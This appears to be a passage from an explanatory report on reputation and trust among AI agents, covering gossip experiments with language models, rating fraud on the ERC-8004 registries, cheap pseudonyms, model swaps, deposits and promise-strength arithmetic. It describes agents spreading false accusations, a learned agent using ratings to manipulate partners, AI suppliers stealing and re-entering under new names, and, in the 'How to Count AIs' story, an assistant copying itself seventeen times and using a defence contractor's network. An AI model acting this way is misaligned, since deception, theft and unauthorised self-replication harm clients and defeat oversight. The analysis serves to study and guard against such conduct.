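| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

The averages come from five runs per model, and results for the last three models varied widely between runs. When the agents knew which round was last, most of the reasoning models refused to help even when they could gossip, as theory predicts for selfish players, but some chat models still helped.

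The researchers also added two agents that never helped, praised each other and falsely accused the rest. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than the liars because they compared the gossip with their own experience. When the researchers replaced messages with a 1 or 0, cooperation dropped sharply unless the agents had first agreed what the numbers meant. For several models, it remained lower even then.

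These results are encouraging, but the gossip was unusually easy to use. Every agent received every message in the same words, so rumours couldn't change as they spread and no agent could mistake a repeated story for a new one. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be better at both telling and detecting lies.

### Learning to manage a reputation

An agent can also learn the value of a reputation by trial and error, but this is difficult because the reward for a good deed arrives late and through other agents. Lin and colleagues call this the influence attribution problem. Their learning agent models how each other agent acts and rates others, using only what it can observe. It then uses calculus to work out how a small change in its behaviour would affect its ratings, its partners' later decisions and its own reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase that reward.

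In one test, the agent faced a partner that never helped and another that helped more when both its own reputation and the agent's were good. The agent earned 99% of a reference payoff based on full cooperation. With two standard methods shown for comparison, the agent ended up helping almost nobody. When each pair met only once in each role, so that help could be rewarded only through reputation, the new method's result fell to 79%.

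The agent also learned what ratings to give. The cooperative partner became more generous when its own reputation improved, so the agent earned more by boosting that reputation. In another test, the agent learned to exploit partners in good standing. Lin and colleagues show that an agent trained only for its own payoff can learn to use its ratings of others to influence them. But they trained a single learner against partners with fixed rules, so they do not show that a whole society of such learners would cooperate.

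### Inflated ratings, retaliation and collusion

Yu and Singh (2002), in *Distributed Reputation Management for Electronic Commerce*, cite research showing that ratings on eBay were almost always positive. Buyers' and sellers' ratings of each other were also highly correlated, which suggests that people returned praise and retaliated against criticism. A client may therefore not report a missing dataset if it expects a bad rating in return.

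Missing ratings distort scores even if every published rating is honest. Suppose a supplier fills 80 of 100 orders, and half of the clients whose orders were filled leave a rating, but only one in ten of the rest do. The record then contains 40 good ratings and 2 bad ones, and the beta rule gives a score of 0.93, although the supplier's actual rate is 0.80. A marketplace could reveal the problem by publishing the number of unrated orders.

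Sellers can also build a good record and then use it to commit one large fraud. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, earned partly from honest sales and partly by rating each other. The buyer became suspicious just before paying. Giving small sales less weight would have made their honest sales count for less, but it would not have discounted false ratings for large sales that never took place.

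### AI agents rated on public blockchains

In January 2026, developers launched ERC-8004, a public rating system for AI agents. It runs on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single party can edit. An identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing its services, and a reputation registry stores ratings that anyone can read. The design also includes a registry for independent checks of agents' work, but nobody had launched it on the main networks by mid-May.

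Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings with a stated payment or task | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
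| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once these are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Overall, about 7% of the 173,473 registrations had a valid file that listed a service, and listing a service does not prove that it works. On Ethereum, 53% of the registrations had no link to a file. Registrations without a valid file that lists a service are not necessarily fraudulent, because owners may reserve a number for later and some platforms register agents in bulk for their users.

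The ratings were even weaker evidence. Hardly any referred to a payment or a task, and the registry does not check the few that did. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the kind of payment these agents normally use. Some of the others may have used a free service or paid in another way, but a client reading their ratings cannot tell whether they did.

The numbers are also hard to interpret. Reviewers can enter almost any value and label it as they like, so some entries are scores out of 5, others are out of 100, and some are revenue in dollars. If a client asks for an agent's average without filtering by label, the registry averages all of them together, so one extreme entry can ruin any score. For example, the most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring its average to 0.

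Capping ratings at 100 would not solve the problem. An agent with *n* ratings and an average of *m* needs *n*(90 − *m*)/10 more perfect ratings to reach an average of 90. An agent with four ratings that average 85, for example, needs two. Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent below 90 on each blockchain needed one perfect rating. A rating typically cost about 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.4 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 0.3 cents on Base. The only rule against self-promotion prevents an agent's owner or operator from rating it, and an owner can get around this by opening another account.

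To find owners who had done so, the researchers looked for reviewers whose accounts had received their first money from the same source. A shared source suggests a common owner but doesn't prove it, because unrelated customers of one currency exchange can also share a source. The largest groups strengthen the case, because their accounts moved through long lists of agents, giving the same scores with the same labels. On Base, one reviewer rated a single agent 1,181 times.

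Among agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ratings raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Xiong and colleagues did not measure whether anyone lost money by relying on these scores.

The ERC-8004 specification warns against unfiltered averages and leaves it to clients or outside services to decide which reviewers to count. Xiong and colleagues found that the services meant to judge reviewers did not yet exist. They recommend fixed scales, a limit on each reviewer's influence, evidence of a real transaction and a median in place of the average. A median is much harder to move when an agent has hundreds of ratings, but rated agents on Ethereum had an average of two. Proof of payment would also be less of an obstacle than it seems, because an owner can pay its own agent from a second account and lose only the fees.

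## When an agent can drop its name or change its model

Reputation deters a breach only when whoever gains from the breach also suffers the loss of trust. An owner who can open a second account to praise its own agent can also open one to escape a bad record. Suppose the supplier takes the client's 40, sends nothing and returns next month under a new name. The supplier loses no orders if clients trust newcomers.

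### Cheap pseudonyms

Friedman and Resnick studied this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), when online forums and auctions were still fairly new. They cite a newspaper report about a woman who won sympathy in an online support group by inventing an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend. When the members found her out, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse. That group banished her too, so she joined a third, where she claimed to have AIDS.

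In one model, members of a large group are paired at random each round. If both cooperate, each gets a payoff of 1, and if both cheat, each gets 0. A player who cheats a cooperative partner gets 2, and the partner loses 1. Everyone can see the full record of every name, but a player can take a new name at any time for free. Some players leave after each round and newcomers replace them, so nobody can tell a real newcomer from a cheat who has taken a new name.

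If names were permanent, players could cooperate almost all the time by punishing anyone who had cheated in the previous round. When players can change names freely, a player can cheat, take a new name and meet the next partner as a trusted newcomer. The group could threaten to stop cooperating after a single breach, but then one troublemaker or one mistyped command would end cooperation for everyone.

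Friedman and Resnick find that a more robust convention is for newcomers to "pay their dues". Established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who put up with it because others will treat them well once they have a record. A cheat who changes names has to start over as a newcomer. They prove that in a large group whose members occasionally make mistakes, no other stable arrangement does much better. If a tenth of the players leave each round, a player stays for ten rounds on average and would earn about 10 points with permanent names. Dues reduce this average by about half a point.

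Real markets have similar customs. When strangers went online to trade cards for the game Magic, the trader without a track record had to send a card first and hope the other would send one back.

### What a new name has to cost

In the running example, let *V* be the value of an established supplier's future trade, and let *F* be what it costs to build up the same trade under a new name. The supplier can expect:

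Deliver: 15 + *dV*

Cheat and return under a new name: 40 + *d*(*V* − *F*)

Delivering is at least as good for the supplier as cheating when *d* × *F* is at least 25. At *d* = 0.9, *F* must be at least about 28. *V* cancels out of the comparison because the supplier keeps its future trade either way. If *F* is zero, the supplier always does better by cheating, however valuable that trade is.

Honest newcomers pay *F* too. At *d* = 0.9, a newcomer's future trade is worth 150, so it still gains 122 by entering. But a supplier that expects to fill only one order would earn 15, so it stays out, and its client misses a possible gain of 60. Honest suppliers will pay a large enough *F* only if *d* is at least 0.625, the same condition under which delivery is profitable when names are permanent.

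Some ways of imposing this cost on newcomers waste more than others. Suppose every newcomer has to give its first dataset away. It spends 25 on the work and misses its usual profit of 15, so *F* is 40, more than enough to make changing names unprofitable. The client gets the dataset, so nothing is wasted. Suppose instead that clients give newcomers only orders a tenth of the normal size. At *d* = 0.9, it takes three such orders to make changing names unprofitable. On each one, the two sides together gain 7.5 instead of 75, unless the client can buy the rest elsewhere. Friedman and Resnick likewise find slow starts less efficient than dues that pass from newcomers to established players.

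An entry fee in money can keep poor players out. Friedman and Resnick imagine a market in which a unit of money matters a hundred times more to poor players than to wealthy ones. If a tenth of the players leave each round, the fee has to be above 110 to stop a wealthy player from cheating and re-entering, but a poor player can expect at most 10 from the whole game. A fixed fee also fails when orders vary in size. A fee of 28 is too low to deter a supplier from cheating on an order five times the usual size, because that would take a fee of about 139.

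### Which entity a record describes

So far, this report has treated each name as belonging to one lasting agent. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) cites John Locke for the long-standing view that a person must persist over time to be bound by their promises, and argues that the personas of language models do not yet persist in this sense. An AI supplier is a combination of a model, a prompt, tools, stored memories and an operator that can quickly change any of them. A record earned by one combination may not predict how the supplier will behave after such a change.

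Companies already sell access to one model under the name of another. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit that flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models because their answers differed from those of the genuine model. In *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), 11 of 24 offerings from resellers failed a test of whether they ran the model they advertised. A provider can also send only some requests to a cheaper model, which *API-TAIL* (2026) describes as harder to detect. An operator that buys access to a model from such a provider may not know that the model behind its agent has changed.

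A client can still learn something from an agent's old record after its model is swapped. In *New Model, Old Habits* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), one model started a series of related tasks and another finished it with the full history of the earlier work in view. The second model tended to adopt the habits of the first. On shopping tasks, a small Qwen model scored about 35 percentage points higher when it continued from a larger model's history than from its own. The larger model checked its work less often when given the small one's history. Replacing the history with a summary weakened the effect. The tasks measured competence, so they don't show whether a habit of keeping promises would also carry over.

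Whether a client should track the operator or the model depends on the failure it wants to avoid. If the operator decides whether to deliver and keeps the 40, the operator's record is the best guide to deliberate cheating, whichever model it uses. Forgetting orders depends more on the model and its memory, so that problem may disappear or get worse with an upgrade.

The opposite problem is that one agent can run under many names. Suppose an owner runs ten copies of a supplier that fills 80% of its orders, and each copy fills ten orders under its own name. There is a 68% chance that at least one name ends up with a perfect record, and the beta rule would give that name a score of 0.92. The owner can drop the others and advertise that one. Clients could avoid being misled by combining the ten records, but only if they knew the names belonged to the same supplier. A client that uses two suppliers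 for safety may also be relying on the same model twice.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses a story to show how hard it can be to assign blame among copies of an agent. An assistant offers to speed up a user's home internet connection, and the user agrees. It then launches 17 copies of itself, which consult other companies' agents. Three months later the FBI asks why the network has been using a defence contractor's access points. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the one that approved the connection. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that agents can currently create other agents without any record of what authority each one acts under.

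An agent's reputation can also pass to a new owner. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) explains that each agent's identity on the ERC-8004 registries is a token, and that the registry records which account controls the token but not necessarily who is behind the account. An owner can therefore sell an agent's track record by transferring the token.

Such sales can also give a supplier that is about to close a reason to fill its last order. It has no future orders to lose, but it can sell its name next month. An honest buyer would pay up to *F* to avoid starting as a newcomer. At *d* = 0.9, a sale at 28 is worth about 25 to the supplier today, just enough to offset the gain from cheating. Friedman and Resnick cite work by Tadelis in which private sales of names preserve cooperation in this way. But a dishonest buyer could pay 28 for the name and take 40 from each of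 several clients before others found out. Clients would be safer if the market announced every sale and they treated a sold name as new, but then nobody would pay for the name and the closing supplier would lose its reason to deliver.

### When a good record is worth stealing from

Gatta and colleagues model a market in which nobody can reliably trace an agent to its owner. Clients see an agent's average rating and how much recent evidence supports it. They send more business to agents that do well on both, so a high rating based on a few jobs attracts little. In each round the agent either works honestly for a fee or steals part of the money clients have entrusted to it. After a theft, it either continues with a damaged record or starts again under a new name. An honest agent also chooses how much effort to put in, and more effort improves its later ratings.

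Let *v* be the business that clients entrust to the agent in each round, *f* the share it earns as a fee and *θ* the share it could steal. *R* is the direct cost of setting up again, and *N* is the present value of the business that the new name will attract. If ratings change very slowly, honest work is at least as profitable as theft when

*fv* / (1 − *d*) ≥ *θv* − *R* + *N*

Without *R* and *N*, this becomes *θ* ≤ *f*/(1 − *d*). In the running example, the supplier earns 15 of every 40 and could steal all 40, so *f* is 0.375, *θ* is 1 and *d* must again be at least 0.625.

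If *θ* is greater than *f*/(1 − *d*), a better reputation makes theft more tempting, because the amount the agent can steal grows faster than the future business it would lose. For example, Gatta and colleagues use a fee of 6%, a stealable share of 70% and a setup cost equal to 5% of the most business an agent can attract in a round. A new name starts with 1% of that maximum. At *d* = 0.9, their formula implies that the agent works honestly until it handles about 45% of the maximum, then steals. A client that judged the agent only by its record would trust it most at that point. At *d* = 0.95, the same agent stays honest at every size.

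The market can also require a deposit in proportion to the agent's business, and the agent forfeits the deposit if it steals. Suppose tying up this money costs the agent 3% of the deposit per round. At *d* = 0.9, a deposit of about 8% of its business is then enough to keep the agent honest at every size, and costs it about 4% of its fees. Larger deposits also make additional business less profitable, which gives honest agents less reason to put effort into their work.

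Gatta and colleagues find that theft is generally worthwhile for a wider range of agents if they can keep part of their record afterwards than if they have to start again. This supports erasing a cheat's whole record instead of just adding a bad rating to it.

The simple formula probably overstates how much a software agent loses by starting again under a new name. When ratings change very slowly, an agent with a new name stays small for a long time, but one that can do thousands of jobs a day might rebuild its record quickly. In the full numerical model, the results move further from the formula as ratings change faster. Gatta and colleagues also assume that the market always takes the deposit after a theft, and they leave out fake ratings, which would make rebuilding even easier.

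### Deposits, trial orders, attestation and liable owners

The main remedies restore different things:

| Remedy | What it restores | Is it enforcement? |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit forfeited on breach | A loss that a new name cannot avoid | Yes, somebody has to judge the breach and take the money |
| Small first orders | A cost of starting again, and a limit on each client's loss | No |
| Attested model version | The link between a record and the software that earned it | No, it is a form of verification |
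| One lasting name per person or company | The link between a breach and later dealings | No, clients only withhold trust |
| Legally liable person or company | A loss for someone who can control the agent | Yes, through a court |

A supplier that would forfeit a deposit of more than 25 does better by delivering, even if it plans to change its name afterward. An honest supplier gets the deposit back and loses only the use of the money in the meantime, whereas it never recovers an entry fee. But a deposit requires somebody to decide whether the dataset arrived, and Friedman and Resnick prefer entry fees partly because fees need no such authority. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes that a program on a blockchain hold the client's payment and release it on proof that the work is complete. This suits tasks whose results a program can check, but a program that checks only for required fields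 would accept a dataset of invented records.

Xu also suggests that agents pledge their reputations as collateral. This adds little if agents can easily get new names, because an agent can lose no more than what it takes to rebuild its reputation. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests requiring agents to hold capital or insurance against the damage they might cause. It compares an agent that copies itself and obtains new credentials to a "phoenix company", which owners set up to escape an old company's debts.

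Small first orders limit a client's loss without needing a judge. A client that pays 4 for a tenth of a dataset can lose only 4. But an owner with a hundred names could take 4 from each of a hundred clients, or 400 in total, so limits on individual names are not enough. *AgentValve* (2026) describes a payment system that limits the total amount honest agents can risk on a connected group of names. Adding fake names to the group does not raise the limit.

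Attestation can detect changes to an agent that keeps the same name. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) simulates a system in which an agent's home organisation certifies its approved model, tools and prompt, and the organisation that receives a request compares them with what the agent is running. When an attacker replaced the model, the agent's key and certificate stayed the same, so identity checks never stopped the attack, but the comparison always did. With the comparison, the system also stopped 100% of altered prompts, up from 27%. However, the checks ran inside the same program as the agents, so the experiment did not test whether a dishonest operator could falsely report what its agent was running.

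Outsiders can sometimes detect a model swap without the operator's help. Wang and colleagues give a model 20 kinds of task in which several tools would work equally well, record which tool it picks over repeated trials and compare the pattern with that of a trusted copy. Their test distinguished all 630 pairs of different models. When a provider had only added its own instructions, the test wrongly indicated a different model 7% of the time, compared with 53% and 67% for two tests based on text. Because added instructions mostly don't affect the test, a client using it may miss one telling the supplier to keep the money. The client also needs a trusted copy, which it will not have if the supplier uses a private model.

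Even perfect attestation gives a supplier no reason to deliver, so clients still need the supplier's track record. If clients discarded that record after every update, honest suppliers would have to earn trust again as newcomers each time they improved their agents. Clients could instead keep the record but give it less weight after an update, as they would after a change of owner.

A market can tie each name to a person or company to stop owners from dropping bad names. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends this so that clients can disregard multiple endorsements from the same owner. The owner does not have to reveal its identity to clients. Friedman and Resnick propose "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers, with each person limited to one per market. The issuer checks who is applying, then signs an identifier it cannot see, like signing a sealed envelope with carbon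 paper inside. Anyone can verify the signature, but neither the clients nor the issuer can tell whose identifier it is. People could still get extra identifiers by borrowing other people's identities.

It is hard to limit each software agent to one identifier. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that systems for proving that each account belongs to a different human rely on biometric data or social connections, whereas operators can duplicate an agent at almost no cost. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues therefore combine four kinds of evidence: a fingerprint of the model, its measured behaviour, a cryptographic key and a link to a responsible human. If one of these changes, clients can at least see which part of the record may no longer apply.

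Making the responsible human legally liable goes further, because the client can then recover its money. Arbel and colleagues call the link from an agent's actions to a human "thin" identity and argue it is not enough. The owner may be bankrupt, dead or in another country, and even a careful owner cannot watch every decision. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes agents that hold their own keys in sealed hardware and can keep running after their owners die, as long as somebody pays for the computing.

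Arbel and colleagues therefore also want "thick" identity, which picks out a lasting agent with stable goals, so that a penalty falls on the agent that misbehaved and can deter it. They propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AI agents would run. It could own property, sign contracts and be sued, and the law would recognise only actions that carried its digital certificate. The agents in charge would need the company's money and computing power to pursue their goals, so they would have reason to share control only with agents that had the same goals. Companies whose agents chose badly would tend to run out of resources.

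A client would not need to know which copy handled its order, because the company would own the assets and bear the loss. The proposal is less convincing about the agents' own incentives, since an agent that expects its operator to replace it next week may care little about the company's future. Competition may also take years to remove badly run companies. Arbel and colleagues expect voluntary adoption to be insufficient, so the law would have to require agents to act through such companies.

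## How an observer can estimate the strength of a promise

A client often has no owner to sue or deposit to claim if a small order isn't delivered, so it has to decide whether to pay on incomplete evidence. To decide, it needs two probabilities. The reliance threshold is the lowest probability of delivery at which paying is worth the risk, and it depends on the client's gains and losses. Promise strength is the client's estimate of the probability of delivery, based on everything it knows about the supplier and the promise. The client should work out the threshold first, because that tells it how precise the estimate has to be. If the threshold is 0.4, the client would pay whether promise strength is 0.8 or 0.9.

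### The reliance threshold

The sociologist James Coleman, in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, compares trusting someone to placing a bet. Let *P* be the chance that the other party performs, *G* the gain if it does and *L* the loss if it doesn't. The bet is worth taking when

*P* / (1 − *P*) > *L* / *G*, or equivalently *P* > *L* / (*L* + *G*)

The client in the running example gains 60 if the dataset arrives and loses 40 if it does not, so its threshold is 40/100 = 0.4.

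In one of Coleman's examples, a Norwegian shipowner phoned the London merchant bank Hambros on a Friday afternoon. A shipyard in Amsterdam would not release his ship without £200,000 in cash, and a weekend's delay would cost him at least £20,000. The bank's manager arranged the payment within minutes, without a contract. Hambros knew how much it could lose, but its gain was mainly future business from the shipowner, which is harder to value. If that business was worth £10,000, the manager needed to be more than 95% sure of repayment.

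The client's gain and loss also depend on its circumstances:

| Client's situation | Gain | Loss | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary order | 60 | 40 | 0.40 |
| It would owe its own customer 50 if the data did not arrive | 60 | 90 | 0.60 |
| It could safely earn 20 elsewhere instead of placing the order | 40 | 60 | 0.60 |
| It could recover half the payment | 60 | 20 | 0.25 |

Some people also mind a loss more than they enjoy a gain of the same size. *Payoffs and perception mediate environmental feedback in an N-player trust game* (2026) derives a threshold for investors like this. An investor who stakes 1 gets *m*/2 back from a trustworthy partner and nothing from an untrustworthy one, and gives losses *λ* times as much weight as gains. Investing is worthwhile if the chance that the partner is trustworthy is at least

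*λ* / (*m*/2 − 1 + *λ*)

If a trustworthy partner returns twice the stake, an investor who weighs gains and losses equally needs at least a 0.5 chance that the partner is trustworthy, and one who gives losses double weight needs 0.67. Similarly, a client that gave losses double weight would need a 0.57 chance of delivery before paying the supplier. Two clients who agree on a supplier's chance of delivery can therefore make different decisions about paying it.

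### Five questions about the supplier

Suppose the client is considering a supplier that it has never used. Other clients have placed three orders with this supplier, each worth 4, and all three arrived. The client can build up its estimate by asking:

1. Can the supplier do the work?
2. Is the promise specific enough for people to recognise a breach?
3. What would the supplier gain by breaking it?
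4. What does its record show for this type of promise and this size of stake?
5. Will the same agent be there to answer for a breach?

**Ability** comes first because a supplier without the raw records will not deliver, whatever its motives. The client asks about the supplier's data, tools and workload, gets good answers, and puts the chance that the supplier can do the work at 0.92. It puts the chance that a willing and able supplier remembers the order and completes it without an accident at 0.95. A willing supplier would therefore deliver with probability 0.92 × 0.95, or about 0.87.

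**Specificity** affects both what the client is estimating and what the supplier would lose by breaking the promise. If the supplier promises "good data soon", it can send 500 poor records next month and say that it delivered. The client would not gain 60 from those records, and other clients would struggle to decide whether to hold them against the supplier. The client therefore asks for 10,000 records with a listed set of fields by noon on Friday.

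The supplier would gain 25 from a breach, as on any order of the usual size. If other clients learn of half of all breaches and the supplier's discount factor is 0.9, a breach puts future orders worth about 67.5 at risk. A supplier that expects to keep trading under its current name therefore does better by delivering.

**The record** of three small orders is good evidence that the supplier has a working system, but weak evidence of what it would do with ten times as much money, because it would have gained only 2.50 by cheating on each order. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) likewise warn in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. If the supplier had kept 8 out of 10 promises on orders of this type and size, the client could use the beta rule's estimate of 0.75. It should not multiply that figure by 0.87, because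 the delivery record already includes failures caused by inability or forgetting.

This supplier looks weak on **continuity**. It has posted no deposit and the client can't trace its owner, so the client estimates only a 20% chance that it would have to keep its name after a breach. If the supplier can easily change its name, only its conscience or its instructions would make it deliver. The client guesses that a quarter of such suppliers would deliver, slightly below the 27% to 52% of people who cooperated without promising in the die experiments, where they had less to gain by refusing.

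The chance that the supplier is willing to deliver is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4, and the chance that it delivers is 0.4 × 0.87, or about 0.35. This is below the threshold, so the client would lose 5 on average by paying.

*Quantitative Promise Theory* (Burgess, 2026) distinguishes three meanings of probability: the frequency of past events, a belief that new evidence can revise, and a calculated tendency that does not rest on data. The client's 0.35 is a belief, and some of the numbers behind it are guesses, so the client should check which of them could change its decision. If 35% of suppliers with disposable names would deliver, instead of 25%, the estimate rises to 0.42 and the client should pay. If the client confirmed that this supplier has to keep its name, the estimate would rise to 0.87. Tracing the owner is therefore a better use of the client's time than asking more about the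 supplier's software. Coleman similarly explains that people search for information to move their estimate as far as possible from the point where the decision could go either way.

### What the promise itself adds

The estimate of 0.35 does not yet account for the supplier's decision to make a promise. Some suppliers accept orders without promising anything, so the client can learn from that decision. How much it learns depends on how often suppliers that will deliver make such promises, compared with suppliers that won't.

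If both kinds promise equally often, the estimate stays at 0.35. Suppose instead that suppliers that will deliver promise 90% of the time, and those that won't promise 60% of the time. Out of 1,000 suppliers like this one, 350 will deliver and 315 of those promise. Of the 650 that won't deliver, 390 promise. The chance that a supplier that has promised will deliver is therefore

315 / (315 + 390) ≈ 0.45

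This estimate is above the threshold, and the client now gains nearly 5 on average by paying. A refusal to promise gives the client more information, because only 35 of the suppliers that will deliver refuse, compared with 260 of those that won't. After a refusal, the estimate falls to 0.12.

The calculation treats a promise only as evidence of what a supplier had already decided to do. Making a promise may also change that decision, as it seems to for many people. If one in ten of the promisers that had meant to cheat delivered because they had promised, the estimate would be about 0.50.

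*Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, 2026) examines what happens when an observer doubts the information it receives. If the observer trusts the figures completely, only their ratio matters, so rates of 0.9% and 0.6% would lead to the same estimate as 90% and 60%, even though the promise would be a hundred times rarer. An observer without complete trust mixes the stated rates with another possible explanation of the message. Suppose the client gives half its weight to the figures of 90% and 60%, and half to the possibility that 75% of both kinds promise. Its rates become 82.5% and 67.5%, and its estimate rises only to 0.397, just below the threshold. With the rarer promise, the same doubts leave the estimate at about 0.35. A client therefore has reason to be cautious about an unusual kind of promise if it isn't sure where its figures come from.

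Some promises separate the two kinds of supplier better than others. The rates below are invented to show the arithmetic, and a client would need records of past promises to replace them:

| What the supplier offers | Rate among suppliers that will deliver | Rate among suppliers that won't | New estimate, starting from 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You can count on us" | 95% | 95% | 0.35 |
| Delivery by Friday | 90% | 60% | 0.45 |
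| Delivery by Friday if the broker's records arrive by Wednesday, otherwise a refund | 40% | 15% | 0.59 |
| Listed fields, number of records and exact deadline | 70% | 25% | 0.60 |
| A deposit that the supplier loses if it fails | 50% | 5% | 0.84 |
| Delivery within an hour, when others need a day | 5% | 30% | 0.08 |

A deposit is informative because it costs a dishonest supplier much more than an honest one. A specific promise is similarly informative if clients will compare the delivery with the details, because a supplier that breaks the promise cannot as easily claim to have kept it. The details alone are weaker evidence, since a language model can produce a convincing list of fields in seconds.

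Conditions on a promise are informative when they make the offer less attractive. A supplier that plans to take the money without delivering has little reason to mention that a broker might fail to do its part. But such a supplier may add a condition to use as an excuse later, so the client should accept only conditions that it can check and that the supplier does not control. "If the broker's records arrive by Wednesday" can meet this standard, but "if we have capacity" does not.

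A supplier that intends to deliver has to consider the cost of everything it promises, while one that doesn't can add a faster deadline or a year of free support at no cost to itself. Unusually generous promises will therefore come disproportionately from suppliers that won't keep them, though some will come from honest suppliers that have misjudged the work.

Every additional promise also creates another way to fail. Bergstra and Burgess note that a promisee that needs all the promises in a bundle can multiply their probabilities. If the client gives probabilities of 0.9 to delivery on time, 0.8 to complete records and 0.9 to confidentiality, the chance that the supplier keeps all three promises is about 0.65, assuming the failures are unrelated. The chance could be as high as 0.8 if a supplier that breaks one promise tends to break the others, or as low as 0.6 if the failures never coincide.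 A client that could manage without complete records should instead treat them as a bonus.

### Smaller first orders and partial checks

If the odds make a large order a bad bet, a smaller order is also a bad bet, although the client risks less money. *Towards Machines that Trust* (2023) proves this for a game in which one player sends money to another, the money grows *K*-fold, and the recipient returns a share *α* of it with probability *p*. The sender expects *αpK* back for every unit sent, so it should send everything if *αpK* is above 1 and nothing if it is below 1. In the client's case, each unit paid to the supplier brings 2.5 units of value if the data arrive, so the probability of delivery must be above 0.4 for an order of any size to be worthwhile.

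The proof also covers cases in which larger transfers make the recipient more likely to return money. The opposite is probably true in the supplier's market, because a larger order gives the supplier more to gain by cheating. A small order can therefore be worthwhile when a large one is not, and its outcome may help the client decide about the next order.

Suppose the client starts with an estimate of 0.35 and first orders a tenth of the usual amount, which gains it 6 if the data arrive and loses it 4 if they don't. Suppliers that would fill a full order also fill the trial order. The value of the trial depends on what the others do:

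| Share of the other suppliers that fill the trial order | Client's average gain on the trial | Estimate for a full order after the trial arrives | Average gain from the trial and any full order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 | 1.00 | 20.5 |
| Half | 2.75 | 0.52 | 10.75 |
| All | 6 | 0.35 | 6 |

If none of the other suppliers fill trial orders, the client pays 0.5 on average to find out exactly which supplier it is dealing with. If they all do, the client makes a small profit but learns nothing, and it should not place the full order. A trial should therefore be large enough to tempt a dishonest supplier, but small enough for the client to afford the loss.

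The client can also check part of the work before it pays. Suppose it spends 2 to check a random sample of the records. A supplier that will deliver produces a good sample 95% of the time, and one that won't deliver produces a good sample 40% of the time. A good sample raises the estimated probability of delivery from 0.35 to 0.56, so the client pays if the sample is good and doesn't if it is bad. On average, the client gains about 7.5 after the cost of the check, compared with nothing if it had refused to order.

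The same sample would not change the client's decision about a supplier it already rated at 0.9, because a bad sample would lower the estimate only to 0.43 and the client would still pay. For a supplier rated at 0.1, a good sample would raise the estimate only to 0.21, and the client would still not pay. The check can change the client's decision only if the initial estimate is between about 0.22 and 0.89.

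Some work is too vague or too expensive to check as a whole. Tomašev and colleagues propose "contract-first decomposition", in which the client keeps dividing a task until it can verify the result of every part. For example, a client could order the dataset in four batches and test each one before paying for the next. The batches may still contradict one another, even if each passes its test.

### Authority that increases with trust

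*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from researchers at Google DeepMind, covers AI agents that pass tasks to other agents. It distinguishes an agent's reputation, which is a public and verifiable history, from the private threshold that each delegator sets for a particular task. An agent with an excellent reputation can therefore meet the threshold for one task but not for another.

Tomašev and colleagues use the word "trust" both for this threshold and for the delegator's belief that the agent will do the task properly. Separating the two is clearer, because a better record should raise the belief, while higher stakes should raise the threshold. Suppose an agent that handles payments would save its owner 60 but could lose 5,000. The threshold is then 0.988, so a 0.95 chance of good performance is not enough.

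The delegator can make such an agent acceptable by limiting the damage it could do. In the framework, agents with little trust work under caps on the value of their transactions and mandatory oversight, while agents with strong reputations work with minimal intervention. If the owner caps the possible loss at 200, the threshold falls to 0.77 and the same agent qualifies. More generally, the largest loss worth risking is

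*L* = *G* × *P* / (1 − *P*)

For a gain of 60, the cap is about 32 at a promise strength of 0.35, 240 at 0.8 and 1,140 at 0.95. But a higher cap may give the agent more reason to cheat, so the owner cannot assume that a probability measured with a cap of 40 still applies with a cap of 1,140.

Tomašev and colleagues also consider whether someone can undo a mistake. An agent that drafts emails can have standing permission because its owner can delete a bad draft. For access to hospital records or critical infrastructure, they recommend permissions that last only as long as the task and, where appropriate, require a human's approval. An agent that delegates part of its task should pass on only the access needed for that part. For short, predictable tasks with little at stake, the burden of these precautions may outweigh their benefit, and the delegator can skip them.

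They would also cancel an agent's access automatically if its reputation suddenly dropped. This would limit the damage from a hijacked agent, but it would also give competitors a reason to post false ratings. A delegator that uses such a rule therefore needs to know that the bad reports describe real dealings.

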